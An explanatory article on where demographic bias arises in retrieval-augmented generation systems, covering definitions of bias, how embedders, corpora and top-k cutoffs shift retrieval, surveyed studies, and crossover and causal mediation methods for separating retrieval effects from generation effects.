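# Does Bias in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enter at the Retriever?

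## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and what does it mean for bias to enter at the retriever?

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a way of building question-answering software. A program first searches a collection of documents, then passes what it finds to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which writes the answer. A language model working alone can draw only on its training, so its knowledge stops at some date. It also sometimes produces fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Search lets the model base its answer on current documents, which the operator can update without retraining the model. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and financial summaries among RAG's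 uses.

In uses like these it matters whether a system serves people of different sexes, races and ages equally well. Bias in a RAG system's answer can come from the language model that wrote it or from the search step, which finishes before the model starts writing. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, concluded from tests on three small language models that fairness degradation in RAG systems "originates at the retrieval stage". Other researchers place the problem in both steps. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it is about what "bias" and "originates" mean.

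### One query through the pipeline

Suppose someone types "Who is a famous scientist?" into a RAG system that searches an encyclopedia.

Before anyone asks a question, the builder assembles the documents, called the corpus, and cuts them into passages of about a paragraph each. In the system built for *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 Wikipedia articles became 129,389 passages. An embedder, a fairly small neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (384 in that system). It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. An index stores the vectors.

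When the question arrives, the embedder converts it into a vector as well. The system then compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest, called the top-k. In an invented example, a passage on Albert Einstein scores 0.71, one on Isaac Newton 0.70, one on Charles Darwin 0.68, one on Marie Curie 0.67 and one on volcanoes 0.12. If k is 3, the system drops the Curie passage along with the one on volcanoes, even though Curie's score is only 0.01 below Darwin's. Some systems add a reranker, which reorders the initial results before the cut. The embedder and any reranker together make up the retriever.

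The system now combines the three surviving passages, the original question, and an instruction to answer from the passages into one text, the prompt. Given this prompt, the language model, here called the generator, writes "Albert Einstein". It could still have named Curie, since its training included plenty about her, but nothing in the prompt points to her. The same generator might also name Einstein without any passages, a condition researchers call the no-retrieval baseline.

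The user's question affects the generator's answer in two ways. The retriever uses it to select passages, and it also appears word for word in the prompt. If the user writes "I am a woman. Who is a famous scientist?", the first sentence can alter the answer by changing which passages are retrieved, by influencing the generator directly, or both. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which of these happened.

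Bias can also come from the corpus. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is a famous singer?" as an example. An embedder biased towards men may favour a document about Michael Jackson, while a corpus biased towards women makes a document about Whitney Houston likelier to be found, and the generator may have its own bias. Kim and colleagues call this bias conflict. They also point out that their measure of the embedder's bias always includes some of the corpus's bias, because an embedder can only pick from the documents it has. If an encyclopedia has ten long articles on male scientists for every one on a woman, a retriever that ranks them perfectly by relevance will still return mostly men. Here, "retriever" means only the system that selects the documents, so bias that comes from the documents themselves does not count as entering at the retriever.

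### Three things that studies call bias

The oldest of the three ideas is that an answer should not depend on a group term that has nothing to do with the task. The formal version, counterfactual fairness, comes from Kusner and colleagues. As *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* explains it, a model treats a person fairly if its output would be the same if only that person's demographic group were different. To test this, researchers ask a question, add or swap a group term, and compare the two answers. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão use this sense of bias, counting a violation whenever the system's output changes after such an edit. Bias of this kind can be small. According to *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of dental X-ray assessments, three recent commercial models changed some of their recommendations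 when the prompt included a race or sex label, but the largest effect was under 6% of the width of one rating category.

Unequal representation can occur even when nobody mentions the user's identity. Kim and colleagues define bias as a systematic skew in the identities or opinions that appear in documents or outputs. For gender, they score a text +1 if it concerns a woman and −1 if it concerns a man, then average over all the questions. Ten answers that name eight men and two women score (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same formula applies to the corpus, the top-ranked documents and the final answers, so their bias can be compared. They chose questions for which either a man or a woman would be a correct answer, so a system can be skewed without making any factual errors.

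A zero on that scale means an even split, but someone could reasonably choose a different standard, such as the historical proportions or the proportions among today's scientists. Counting names also gives every document equal weight, although readers and language models may pay far more attention to the first result than to the fifth. Search engine researchers therefore measure exposure, the share of attention that each group's documents receive. *Measuring the fairness gap between retrieval and generation in RAG systems* extends such measures to RAG by estimating how much each retrieved document influenced the answer, beyond its rank.

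The third meaning is reliance on stereotypes. Tests for this ask questions that the text leaves unanswered and check whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, quote an example from the widely used Bias Benchmark for QA. Two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the model must answer who was unable to understand the discussion. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, so a model that picks the person in the wheelchair has relied on a stereotype. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) applies tests of this kind before and after adding retrieval, across more than 13 types of bias.

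A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the encyclopedia system answers "Albert Einstein" whoever is asking, and names men for every similar question, it passes the group-term test perfectly but has a representation score of −1. A second system might name women and men equally often overall, but give Curie to users who call themselves women and Einstein to users who call themselves men. Its representation score is zero, yet it fails the group-term test on nearly every question. A third might ignore who is asking and name as many women as men, but describe Curie chiefly as her husband's assistant, which only a stereotype test would detect.

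The three kinds of bias can also be measured at the search step alone. The first appears as a retrieval shift, meaning the retrieved documents change when someone adds or swaps a group term. The second appears in the make-up of the top-k, and the third in what the passages say. A finding about one does not carry over to the others. For example, evidence that embedders favour documents about men does not show that they react to the identity of the person asking.

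### When a difference is legitimate

Sometimes the groups should get different answers, but all of this assumes they should get the same one. A doctor asking about sudden abdominal pain needs to hear about ectopic pregnancy if the patient is a thirty-year-old woman, but not if the patient is a man. A drug dose that suits an adult can harm an infant. A system that gave identical answers in these cases would pass the group-term test but endanger patients.

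Wang and colleagues argue that research on language models has largely overlooked this. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were built on the idea that a model should not differentiate between groups. They offer legal counterexamples. The military draft in the United States applies only to men. An employer that bans headwear may forbid a baseball cap, but a hijab calls for religious accommodation. One can look up the answers in these cases, but others depend on values. For example, Wang and colleagues ask whether there should be a greater effort to bring a given group into a given occupation, and they accept that users may disagree with the values behind such questions.

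Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, call the equal-treatment rule "formal equality" and the ability to see when group differences matter "difference awareness". They suggest that models often fall back on formal equality because it is easier to apply. A test that rewards identical answers cannot distinguish a model that has judged the group term irrelevant from one that always ignores it.

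A fair test of sensitivity therefore needs questions whose correct answer does not depend on the group. Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explicitly require this and give the example "What is really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" In medicine, judging whether the correct answer depends on the group takes expertise. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026), three specialist physicians graded pairs of answers and judged whether the ideal answers should differ. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, once for a white patient and once for a Hispanic one. All three physicians said the ideal answers should match. The model recommended opioids in both cases, but only the answer about the Hispanic patient mentioned cultural factors and fears of addiction, and all three physicians marked the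 pair as biased.

Careless edits can also make it unclear why an answer changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) adds a short demographic description before medical exam questions, with a default age of 45 if the question gives none. A description of a 45-year-old could therefore precede a case about a newborn, and if the answer changes, the contradiction may be the reason. For this reason, the paper describes its procedure as a stress test, not a clean causal intervention.

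The position of the group term in the query also matters for retrieval. In "Who is a famous Black scientist?" the term is part of the request, so returning the same passages as before would be a retrieval failure. In "I am Black. Who is a famous scientist?" the same word describes the asker. Most people would call it irrelevant there, though a teenager looking for a role model might disagree.

### Four readings of one claim

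Suppose a tester asks 100 suitable questions twice, once plain and once with "I am a woman" in front, and 30 of the answers change when they should not. Saying that this bias enters at the retriever could mean at least four things, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before.

1. **A disparity is measurable there first.** The retrieved passages differ within some of the pairs. The tester can establish this by comparing passages, without running the generator at all. The word "first" adds little, because the retriever always acts first. Nor does a difference in passages have to do any harm, since two different sets of documents can support the same correct answer.
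2. **The retriever causes some of the biased answers.** At least a few of the 30 answers would have stayed the same if the passages had stayed the same, with "I am a woman" still in the prompt. Observation alone cannot show this, because the added sentence travels by both routes at once. The tester has to hold one route fixed.
3. **It causes most of them.** Now more than 15 of the 30 must depend on the change in passages. That takes a count over a fair sample of questions and groups, and a rule for answers that either route would have changed by itself. The result may also belong to one combination of corpus, retriever and generator.
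4. **The answers would be fair without it.** All 30 changes disappear once the retriever treats both versions alike, and no new ones appear. New ones are possible, because a lean in the retriever can cancel an opposite lean in the generator, as in the bias conflict that Kim and colleagues describe. The phrase "without it" is slippery as well: a generator might treat everyone alike when it has neutral passages to work from, and still be biased when it answers from memory.

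The paired design that most studies use cannot by itself establish more than the first reading. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* swaps one demographic detail at a time in psychiatric cases. It states that a changed diagnosis shows that the demographic change "caused the difference", but that the design does not reveal why the model responded to it. In a RAG system, explaining why includes identifying which component was responsible.

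Oliveira, Silva and Fontão shift between these readings. They use the first when they write that the retrieved content changed "before any generation occurred", and the third when they call bias introduced during retrieval "the primary driver" of the unfair answers. "Originates at the retrieval stage" could mean either, and a hurried reader could take it for the fourth. The 2026 version is more careful in places. It describes sensitivity to group terms as more strongly associated with retrieval than with the later stages, and it acknowledges that the researchers did not experimentally manipulate the embedder. But its conclusion still attributes most violations to defects that begin in retrieval.

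Few researchers would dispute the second reading, that retrieval contributes to bias. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts from the premise that retrieved documents can skew answers towards one group. Haque, Fu and colleagues, in *Fair RAG*, describe retrievers that surface skewed context and generators that pass the skew on into decisions. Ni and colleagues hold that unfairness can come from both retrieval and generation. Disagreement starts with the third reading, which requires saying how much retrieval contributes.

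## How can a retriever treat demographic groups differently?

A retriever compares texts and returns the closest matches. Although it keeps no record of anyone's sex, race or age, groups can fare differently because of the words in the query, the associations the embedder learned in training, the documents in the corpus, or the cutoff that decides how many documents the retriever returns. These causes often act together, which is one reason it is hard to say how much retrieval contributes to bias.

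### A group term moves the query

An embedder represents a whole query with one vector, so every word can change the vector's direction, including a word that only describes the patient or the asker. Two dimensions are enough to see what can follow. Let the horizontal axis stand for a medical topic, say chest pain, and the vertical axis for a demographic group. (Real embedders use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single one rarely has such a tidy meaning.)

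A neutral question about chest pain has the vector (1, 0). A document on treating chest pain sits at (0.95, 0.31). Another document, at (0.6, 0.8), mentions the patient's ethnic group throughout but concerns a different illness. When the doctor adds the patient's ethnicity to the question, the query moves to (0.8, 0.6). All these vectors have a length of about 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products of the coordinates:

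| Document | Neutral query (1, 0) | Query with group term (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | 0.76 + 0.19 = 0.95 |
| Group-matched, irrelevant (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |

If the system passes on only the top document, the generator now reads about the wrong illness. The relevant document is as close to the query as before, but it drops to second place because the other document's score rose by 0.36. The documents swap places once the query has turned about 36 degrees, to the point halfway between them. The turn to (0.8, 0.6) is about 37 degrees, so a slightly smaller turn would have changed the scores but not the ranking.

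*Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes this pattern in medical systems. The researchers changed patient demographics in questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and gave them to three medical RAG systems and two language models working alone. The RAG systems were substantially more sensitive to the changes than the language models were. In the retrieved evidence, the changes frequently replaced clinically relevant documents with literature that matched the patient's group but had no bearing on the clinical problem. Filtering the results with a classifier helped only partly, as one would expect, since a filter can remove irrelevant documents but cannot recover relevant ones that the search missed.

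The evidence about documents is stronger here than the comparison of three RAG systems with two standalone models. RAG systems and standalone models can differ in more than retrieval, so the comparison isolates the effect of retrieval only where both use the same generator.

By contrast, *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* found no new disparities when retrieval was added, whether through keyword search or MedCPT, a dense medical retriever. It also used altered MedQA questions, with 300 pairs for gender and 300 for ethnicity, and the edits did not change the correct answers. The language model GPT-4o Mini got 69–71% right on its first answer without retrieval, and accuracy rose to the low-to-mid 70s with either retrieval method.

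The two results are compatible because accuracy can be equal across groups even when many individual answers change, provided that about as many change for the better as for the worse. The test could also have missed a small gap. With 300 questions on each side and accuracy near 70%, a difference of less than about seven percentage points would not be statistically significant.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured how much names change a text's vector in 14 embedding models. They took short summaries of films and books, made 20 versions of each with different personal and country names, and compared the versions' vectors. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model. In one of their examples, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it, and a second text tells the same story about Jelani. In a third text, Alejandro tracks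 the injured bird and uses it as food. Thirteen of the 14 models placed the two Alejandro stories closer together than the two stories in which the bird is fed.

This shows that names have a large effect, but not that any group is disadvantaged. The effect persisted when all the substitute names came from the same country, so much of it is unrelated to ethnicity. Film plots also name their characters repeatedly, while a query usually names a person once.

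Dialect seems to move vectors much less. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared 429 sentences in Standard American English with rewrites in five dialects, and the average cosine exceeded 0.98 for each dialect. If a query vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.98 with its original, the two are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart, so a document's score can in principle change by up to 0.2. Most changes will be far smaller, because in hundreds of dimensions the query mostly moves in directions irrelevant to any one document. But even a small change can matter. In the encyclopedia example, a gap of 0.01 decided whether the generator received the text about Marie Curie.

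A system's builder can prevent this by leaving names and demographic details out of the search query. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), a study of opioid prescribing, did this when searching 77 guidelines on pain management. Each case had a single query, which retrieved the same ten passages for every version of the patient, so any difference between the answers had to arise in the generator. However, a query without demographic details can't target group-specific advice in the cases that call for it.

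### Keyword search and dense retrieval

Searching with vectors is called dense retrieval. The older alternative is keyword search, whose standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in long documents.

BM25 scores a document by summing over words, so the effect of a group term is easy to trace. Adding "Hispanic" to a query raises the scores of documents that contain "Hispanic" and leaves all others unchanged. In a dense retriever, the same word shifts the query vector, which changes nearly every score. Documents may rise because they mention Mexico City or a Spanish surname. BM25 doesn't make such associations, but it also fails to match the spelling "docta" to "doctor".

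The evidence is mixed on whether keyword search treats demographic groups more equally than dense retrieval. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, wrote versions of medical questions for different races and genders and measured how far the retrieved documents overlapped. With ten documents per query, the overlap was 72.2% for BM25, a keyword method, and 65.1% for Contriever, a dense retriever. Their measure divides the number of shared documents by the number of distinct documents across the lists. For two lists of ten, those percentages correspond to about 8.4 and 7.9 shared documents, a difference of about half a document.

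Contriever had the larger retrieval shift but the smaller accuracy gap. The share of correct answers differed between the best-served and worst-served groups by 8 percentage points with Contriever and by 12 with BM25. Answers were also better overall with Contriever. These figures need some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, the overlap changes with the language model that writes the answer, which is odd because the search finishes before the model starts. Ji and colleagues also do not compare their edits with neutral ones of the same length, and almost any added words will change a few of the ten documents.

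*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with five dense retrievers on a different signal, the political slant of a question. In a controlled test with left-leaning and right-leaning questions about the same news story, every retriever returned articles that matched the slant of the question. BM25 had the second-largest gap between the two kinds of question among the six retrievers.

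The two methods also overlap somewhat. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues list literal matching among the systematic biases of dense retrievers, along with preferences for short documents and repeated words. A dense retriever may therefore respond to a group term partly by matching it as a keyword and partly through what it has learned about the group.

### What the embedder has learned

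An embedder learns from large amounts of human writing which texts belong together. If that writing links surgeons with men, the words "surgeon" and "he" may end up with similar vectors. The retriever can then rank documents about one group higher even when the question doesn't mention any group.

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, tested search rankings for gender bias before RAG systems were common. They used only queries without gendered words, because a query about women should return documents about women. BM25, a keyword-matching method, found passages for each query, and neural models then reordered them. All the rankings were biased towards men, the neural ones more so than BM25's. Going back to BM25 would have reduced the bias but made search much worse. On one measure of ranking quality, BM25 scored 0.192 and the largest neural model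 0.353.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) searched five small embedders for the source of such differences. Their data contain 118 gender-neutral queries, each paired with documents in male, female and neutral versions that are otherwise identical. They ran the embedder on two versions, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how far the score moved. If copying a value closes the gap between the two scores, that part of the network carries the gender signal.

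The gender signal was present in the vectors for the individual words, before any further processing. A few attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) in the later layers then carried it into the document's final vector. Switching these heads off narrowed the score differences, except for some of the largest. In those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?" These heads also matched the document's words with the query's, so deleting the gender signal risks making the search worse.

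Fine-tuning can change these associations. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026), of the recruitment company Randstad, compared six embedding models of the kind that match CVs with job advertisements. Yadav used 99,000 short biographies from 28 professions to measure how similar men's and women's biographies within a profession are in each model's embeddings, and counts lower similarity as more bias. One base model scored 0.776. Fine-tuning it to sort document pairs into relevant and irrelevant barely changed the score (0.764), but fine-tuning it to imitate another model's output (distillation) lowered it to 0.599.

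That drop is hard to interpret because fine-tuning may spread all biographies further apart, which would make men's and women's less similar even if gender played no part. When Yadav adjusted the overall shape of the vector space to check for such effects, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, which measures whether a sentence is closer to a stereotyped ending than to an anti-stereotyped one, gives some support. For stereotypes about professions, the average difference rose from 0.002 in the base model to 0.013 after distillation.

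An earlier version of Yadav's analysis treated every pairing of a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation, up to 290 million for one profession. This made a meaningless difference of 0.0046 look overwhelmingly statistically significant. Yadav fixed this by comparing the 28 professions instead.

None of these measurements shows how retrievers rank different demographic groups. An audit of CV retrieval that Wilson and Caliskan published in 2024 comes closer. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the embedders in that audit favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men were the most disadvantaged.

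Tang and colleagues measured directly how dialect affects rankings. They took 4,999 patients' questions from a medical website and rewrote each one three times with features of African American Language. For example, "How can the renal function be monitored in a patient" became "how might can that renal functions be monitored in one patient". Each retriever then had to find the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. It scored 1 for ranking that reply first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

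All six retrievers did worse on the rewritten questions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. That is equivalent to the right reply slipping from first to second place in roughly one in every 10 to 20 questions. Tang and colleagues say the clumsy automatic rewriting probably inflates the gap. But when they compared 647 real questions in African American Language with 659 in mainstream English, the gap was even larger for five of the six retrievers. Those questions came from different patients with different complaints, so dialect is not the only possible explanation.

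Tang and colleagues argue that the retrievers respond to more than vocabulary. They scored each question by how typical its words are of one dialect, then estimated how large the gap would be if the scores were equal. The gap hardly shrank, going from 0.050 to 0.047 for one dense retriever. But BM25's gap did not shrink either, and BM25 responds only to words. The vocabulary score must therefore miss some of the words' effect, and the same could be true for the dense retrievers. A simple classifier could also tell the two dialects apart almost perfectly from the query vectors. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the vectors contain information about dialect but does not show that the ranking depends on it.

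### What the corpus contains

Even an embedder without any such associations will return mostly men from an encyclopedia that is mostly about men. Gaps in a corpus matter too. Ji and colleagues describe an Asian non-binary person with chronic kidney disease who asks about transplant guidelines. The system returned a 2009 guideline for children. The corpus may not have contained a better document, in which case no embedder could have found one.

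Documents can also differ in how they label groups. Imagine a medical library in which studies of women say "women" in every paragraph, while studies of men just say "patients". Adding "woman" to a query would pull it towards the labelled studies, even those about other illnesses. Adding "man" would have less effect because few studies use the word, so the results would stay on topic. Women and men could therefore get different results even if the embedder treated both words the same way.

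### The cutoff

The top-k cutoff can exclude a group entirely even when its documents score only slightly lower. Suppose a corpus contains two versions of every biography, one with male pronouns and one with female pronouns, and the embedder always scores the male version 0.01 higher. If k is 1, every document that reaches the generator is about a man.

A higher k reduces this effect. In the two-dimensional example, a system that passes on two documents would give the generator both, whichever ranked first. How much their order still matters depends on how the generator uses them. Ji and colleagues found that going from 10 documents to 20 narrowed Contriever's accuracy gap between groups from 8 points to 6, while the overlap between the groups' lists fell slightly, from 65.1% to 62.7%. A longer list reaches further down the ranking, where many documents may have nearly the same score and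 a small shift can swap one for another. These swaps are often harmless, so low overlap alone is weak evidence of who is worse off.

### Why the embedder and the corpus are hard to separate

Kim and colleagues used an embedder called GTE-base to retrieve documents from a Wikipedia-based corpus for questions about famous people. The top documents for these questions scored −0.25 on a scale from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). If every document had been about either a man or a woman, that would mean five about men for every three about women. This score could come from a neutral embedder searching a corpus with the same ratio, or from an embedder that favours men searching a balanced corpus.

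Chen and colleagues compared pairs of documents that differed only in gendered words, so the corpus could not explain a difference in score. But real collections do not come in matched pairs, so this does not show how much the difference matters in practice. Tang and colleagues instead balanced a real corpus of about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources for each story. Retrieval still followed the slant of the question, but the effect was small, with about one article in a top ten switching sides for every four to nine pairs of questions.

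The ICML study draws a stronger conclusion, placing the root cause in "the retrieval representation itself", meaning the vectors, because its retrieval shifts persisted even without a strong demographic imbalance in the corpus as a whole. This rules out a strong overall imbalance as the cause, but not other causes in the corpus. A library can have as much text about women as about men overall and still have little on heart disease in women. It can also label groups unevenly, as in the example above. Ruling these out would require checking the balance topic by topic, or changing the embedder while keeping the documents the same.

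## How can the effects of retrieval and generation be told apart?

Oliveira and colleagues added a group term to a question and compared the answers. This method cannot separate the effects of retrieval and generation, because the term appears in the generator's prompt and also affects which passages are retrieved.

To separate the two effects, the tester has to change what one component receives and keep the other's input the same. Recording which passages changed isn't enough. If the answers change mainly on questions whose passages also changed, the new passages may have altered the answers, but question length could also explain the pattern. Adding "I am a woman" nearly doubles the length of a five-word question but barely lengthens a fifty-word one, so short questions could show more changes in both passages and answers even if the passages had no influence on the answers.

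### Changing one part at a time

The simplest method is to compare a model's answers with and without retrieval. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, asked a language model which of two Wikipedia articles, one about a woman and one about a man, was relevant to a topic. When neither was relevant, the model answered correctly 52% of the time without retrieved passages and 22% of the time with them. The gap between the groups also grew, from 0.06 to 0.17 in favour of women, on a scale where 0 means equal treatment. When both articles were relevant, the gap hardly changed. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (2026) also examines how adding a retriever affects fairness, but between groups of queries.

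The wider gap could have causes other than biased documents. The passages also more than halved the model's accuracy, and a model that is mostly wrong may lean towards one group for reasons unrelated to the passages' content. Retrieval also makes the prompt much longer. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), which is not about bias, shows how to check for the effect of length. The generator receives either one document containing the answer, five copies of that document, or the five documents that the search returned. Any difference between one copy and five comes from length and repetition, while any difference between five copies and the search results comes from the other documents. Even with such checks, the baseline shows only how the generator behaves when it answers from memory, which may differ from how it behaves when it is given text to read.

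Testers can isolate the generator's effect by giving it the same documents with every version of a question. The opioid study *Beyond Binary Audits* did this. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tested reworded questions, with no demographic changes, in three settings: without documents, with identical documents, and through the whole pipeline. Redundant or ambiguous wording changed the generator's internal state even when the documents were identical, so a query's wording can affect the generator directly. However, results from this design may hold only for the documents chosen. A generator could treat all users alike when given neutral passages but treat them differently when a passage mentions their group.

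Researchers can test the other route by changing the documents while keeping the question the same. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), every generator showed more gender bias when it retrieved from a stereotyped set of documents, and less when it retrieved from an anti-stereotyped set. Using a larger or better-aligned model did not prevent the increase. These results show that documents can bias answers, but the researchers chose these sets for their stereotypes. Adding "I am a woman" to a query may never make a real retriever return documents this one-sided.

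Altering the corpus or the embedder is closer to how a real system would change. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues found retrieval can bias a fair generator's answers even after every biased document is removed from the corpus. But removing documents also moves others into the top-k, so a change in the answers may come from the replacements. Kim and colleagues altered the embedder and kept the language model and corpus the same. Retraining an embedder can affect how well it finds relevant passages as well as which group it favours. Their questions also named no group, so the results concern unequal representation rather than reactions to the asker.

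### The crossover test

The crossover test gives the retriever and the generator different versions of the query. The tester searches with the plain question and saves the passages, then searches with the same question with the group term added and saves those passages too. Each set of passages goes into two prompts, one with the plain question and one with the group term added. The generator answers all four prompts.

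An ordinary test would use only two of these prompts. The other two are artificial mixtures. In one, the generator reads "Who is a famous scientist?" with the passages found for "I am a woman. Who is a famous scientist?" In the other, it reads the longer question with the passages found for the shorter one.

Let Y(r, g) be the rate of biased answers when the retriever sees version r and the generator sees version g, with 0 for the plain query and 1 for the query with the group term. Graders must be able to judge each answer separately, for example by marking whether it relies on a stereotype, and should not know which prompt produced it. Here are the results of an invented test:

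| | Generator sees the plain query | Generator sees the group term |
|---|---|---|
| **Retriever sees the plain query** | Y(0,0) = 10% | Y(0,1) = 19% |
| **Retriever sees the group term** | Y(1,0) = 16% | Y(1,1) = 30% |

An ordinary test would report only that bias rose from 10% to 30%. The crossover divides the 20 points as follows:

- Retrieval effect: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 16 − 10 = 6 points
- Generation effect: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 19 − 10 = 9 points
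- Interaction: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 30 − 16 − 19 + 10 = 5 points

If the two effects added up, the rate would have reached 10 + 6 + 9 = 25%. The interaction is the other 5 points, which appear only when both components receive the group term. For example, a retrieved passage might claim that women exaggerate pain. The generator has no basis for applying this to a patient whose sex isn't given, and without the passage it might give a woman good advice. In that case, it gives her bad advice only when it receives both the passage and her sex.

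The retriever's share of the rise depends on how the interaction is assigned. The retriever accounts for 6 of the 20 points (30%) if none of the interaction is assigned to it, and 11 (55%) if all of it is. The generator accounts for the remaining 70% or 45%. Splitting the interaction evenly would give the retriever 42.5%, but an even split is just a convention.

It is often more useful to ask what a repair would achieve. Hiding the group term from the retriever would cut the rate of biased answers from 30% to 19%, or 11 points. Hiding it from the generator would cut the rate to 16%, or 14 points. These reductions add up to 25 points, though the group term added only 20, because either repair removes the interaction, which is therefore counted twice. Each repair would undo more than half of the rise, so in this sense the retriever and the generator can both cause most of the bias. Evidence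 that fixing retrieval would prevent most of the rise therefore doesn't show that the generator matters less.

The averages can conceal further differences between questions. Suppose the invented test had 100 questions, and the group term never made an answer less biased. The same four rates would arise if:

- two answers became biased only because the retriever saw the term
- five became biased only because the generator saw it
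- four became biased if either component saw it
- nine became biased only if both did

The nine raise the interaction and the four lower it, for a net 5 points. If answers that either component can spoil outnumbered the other kind, the interaction would be negative, and hiding the term from just one component would achieve little. Since every question appears in all four cells, a tester can count these cases directly if the generator's answers are stable enough between runs.

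The crossover treats the search as a single step, so it can't show whether the 6 points come from the embedder, the corpus or both. Separating their effects still requires changing one of them. The crossover also gives no information about the 10% of answers that are biased when nobody mentions a group. If a system names mostly men in answer to every question, the crossover may show no effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

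Statisticians use the same arithmetic in causal mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect in two. The indirect effect is the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. In a RAG system, the treatment is the group term, the mediator is the set of retrieved documents, and the outcome is whether the answer is biased.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates this with hiring discrimination. An applicant's sex might affect an employer's decision directly, or indirectly through the applicant's qualifications. Courts are interested in the direct effect, which is whether the employer would have made a different decision if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. If the law prevented employers from learning an applicant's sex, any remaining preference would be the indirect effect.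 The equivalent in RAG is to give the group term to the retriever but hide it from the generator, as in Y(1,0).

*Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (Linden, 2026) gives the standard definitions, which put the treatment first and the mediator second, the reverse of the order in Y(r, g). To avoid confusion, let B(t, M(s)) be the rate of biased answers when the generator sees version t of the query with the documents retrieved for version s.

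| Effect | Definition | Crossover cells | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | B(1, M(1)) − B(0, M(0)) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 20 points |
| Natural direct effect | B(1, M(0)) − B(0, M(0)) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 9 points |
| Natural indirect effect | B(1, M(1)) − B(1, M(0)) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 11 points |
| Pure natural indirect effect | B(0, M(1)) − B(0, M(0)) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 6 points |
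| Total natural direct effect | B(1, M(1)) − B(0, M(1)) | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 14 points |

The total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect (9 + 11). It also equals the pure natural indirect effect plus the total natural direct effect (6 + 14). The two versions of the indirect effect differ by the interaction, as do the two direct effects.

The names of these effects vary between authors. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the one Linden calls "pure". Two teams could therefore analyse the same RAG system correctly and report natural indirect effects of 6 and 11 points, so a reader needs to see the formula.

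Mediation analysis also shows why changing one part at a time can miss an effect entirely. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example of a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects, measured from the untreated state, are both zero even though the drug works. A RAG system could likewise show no bias when each route is tested alone and still give biased answers in use.

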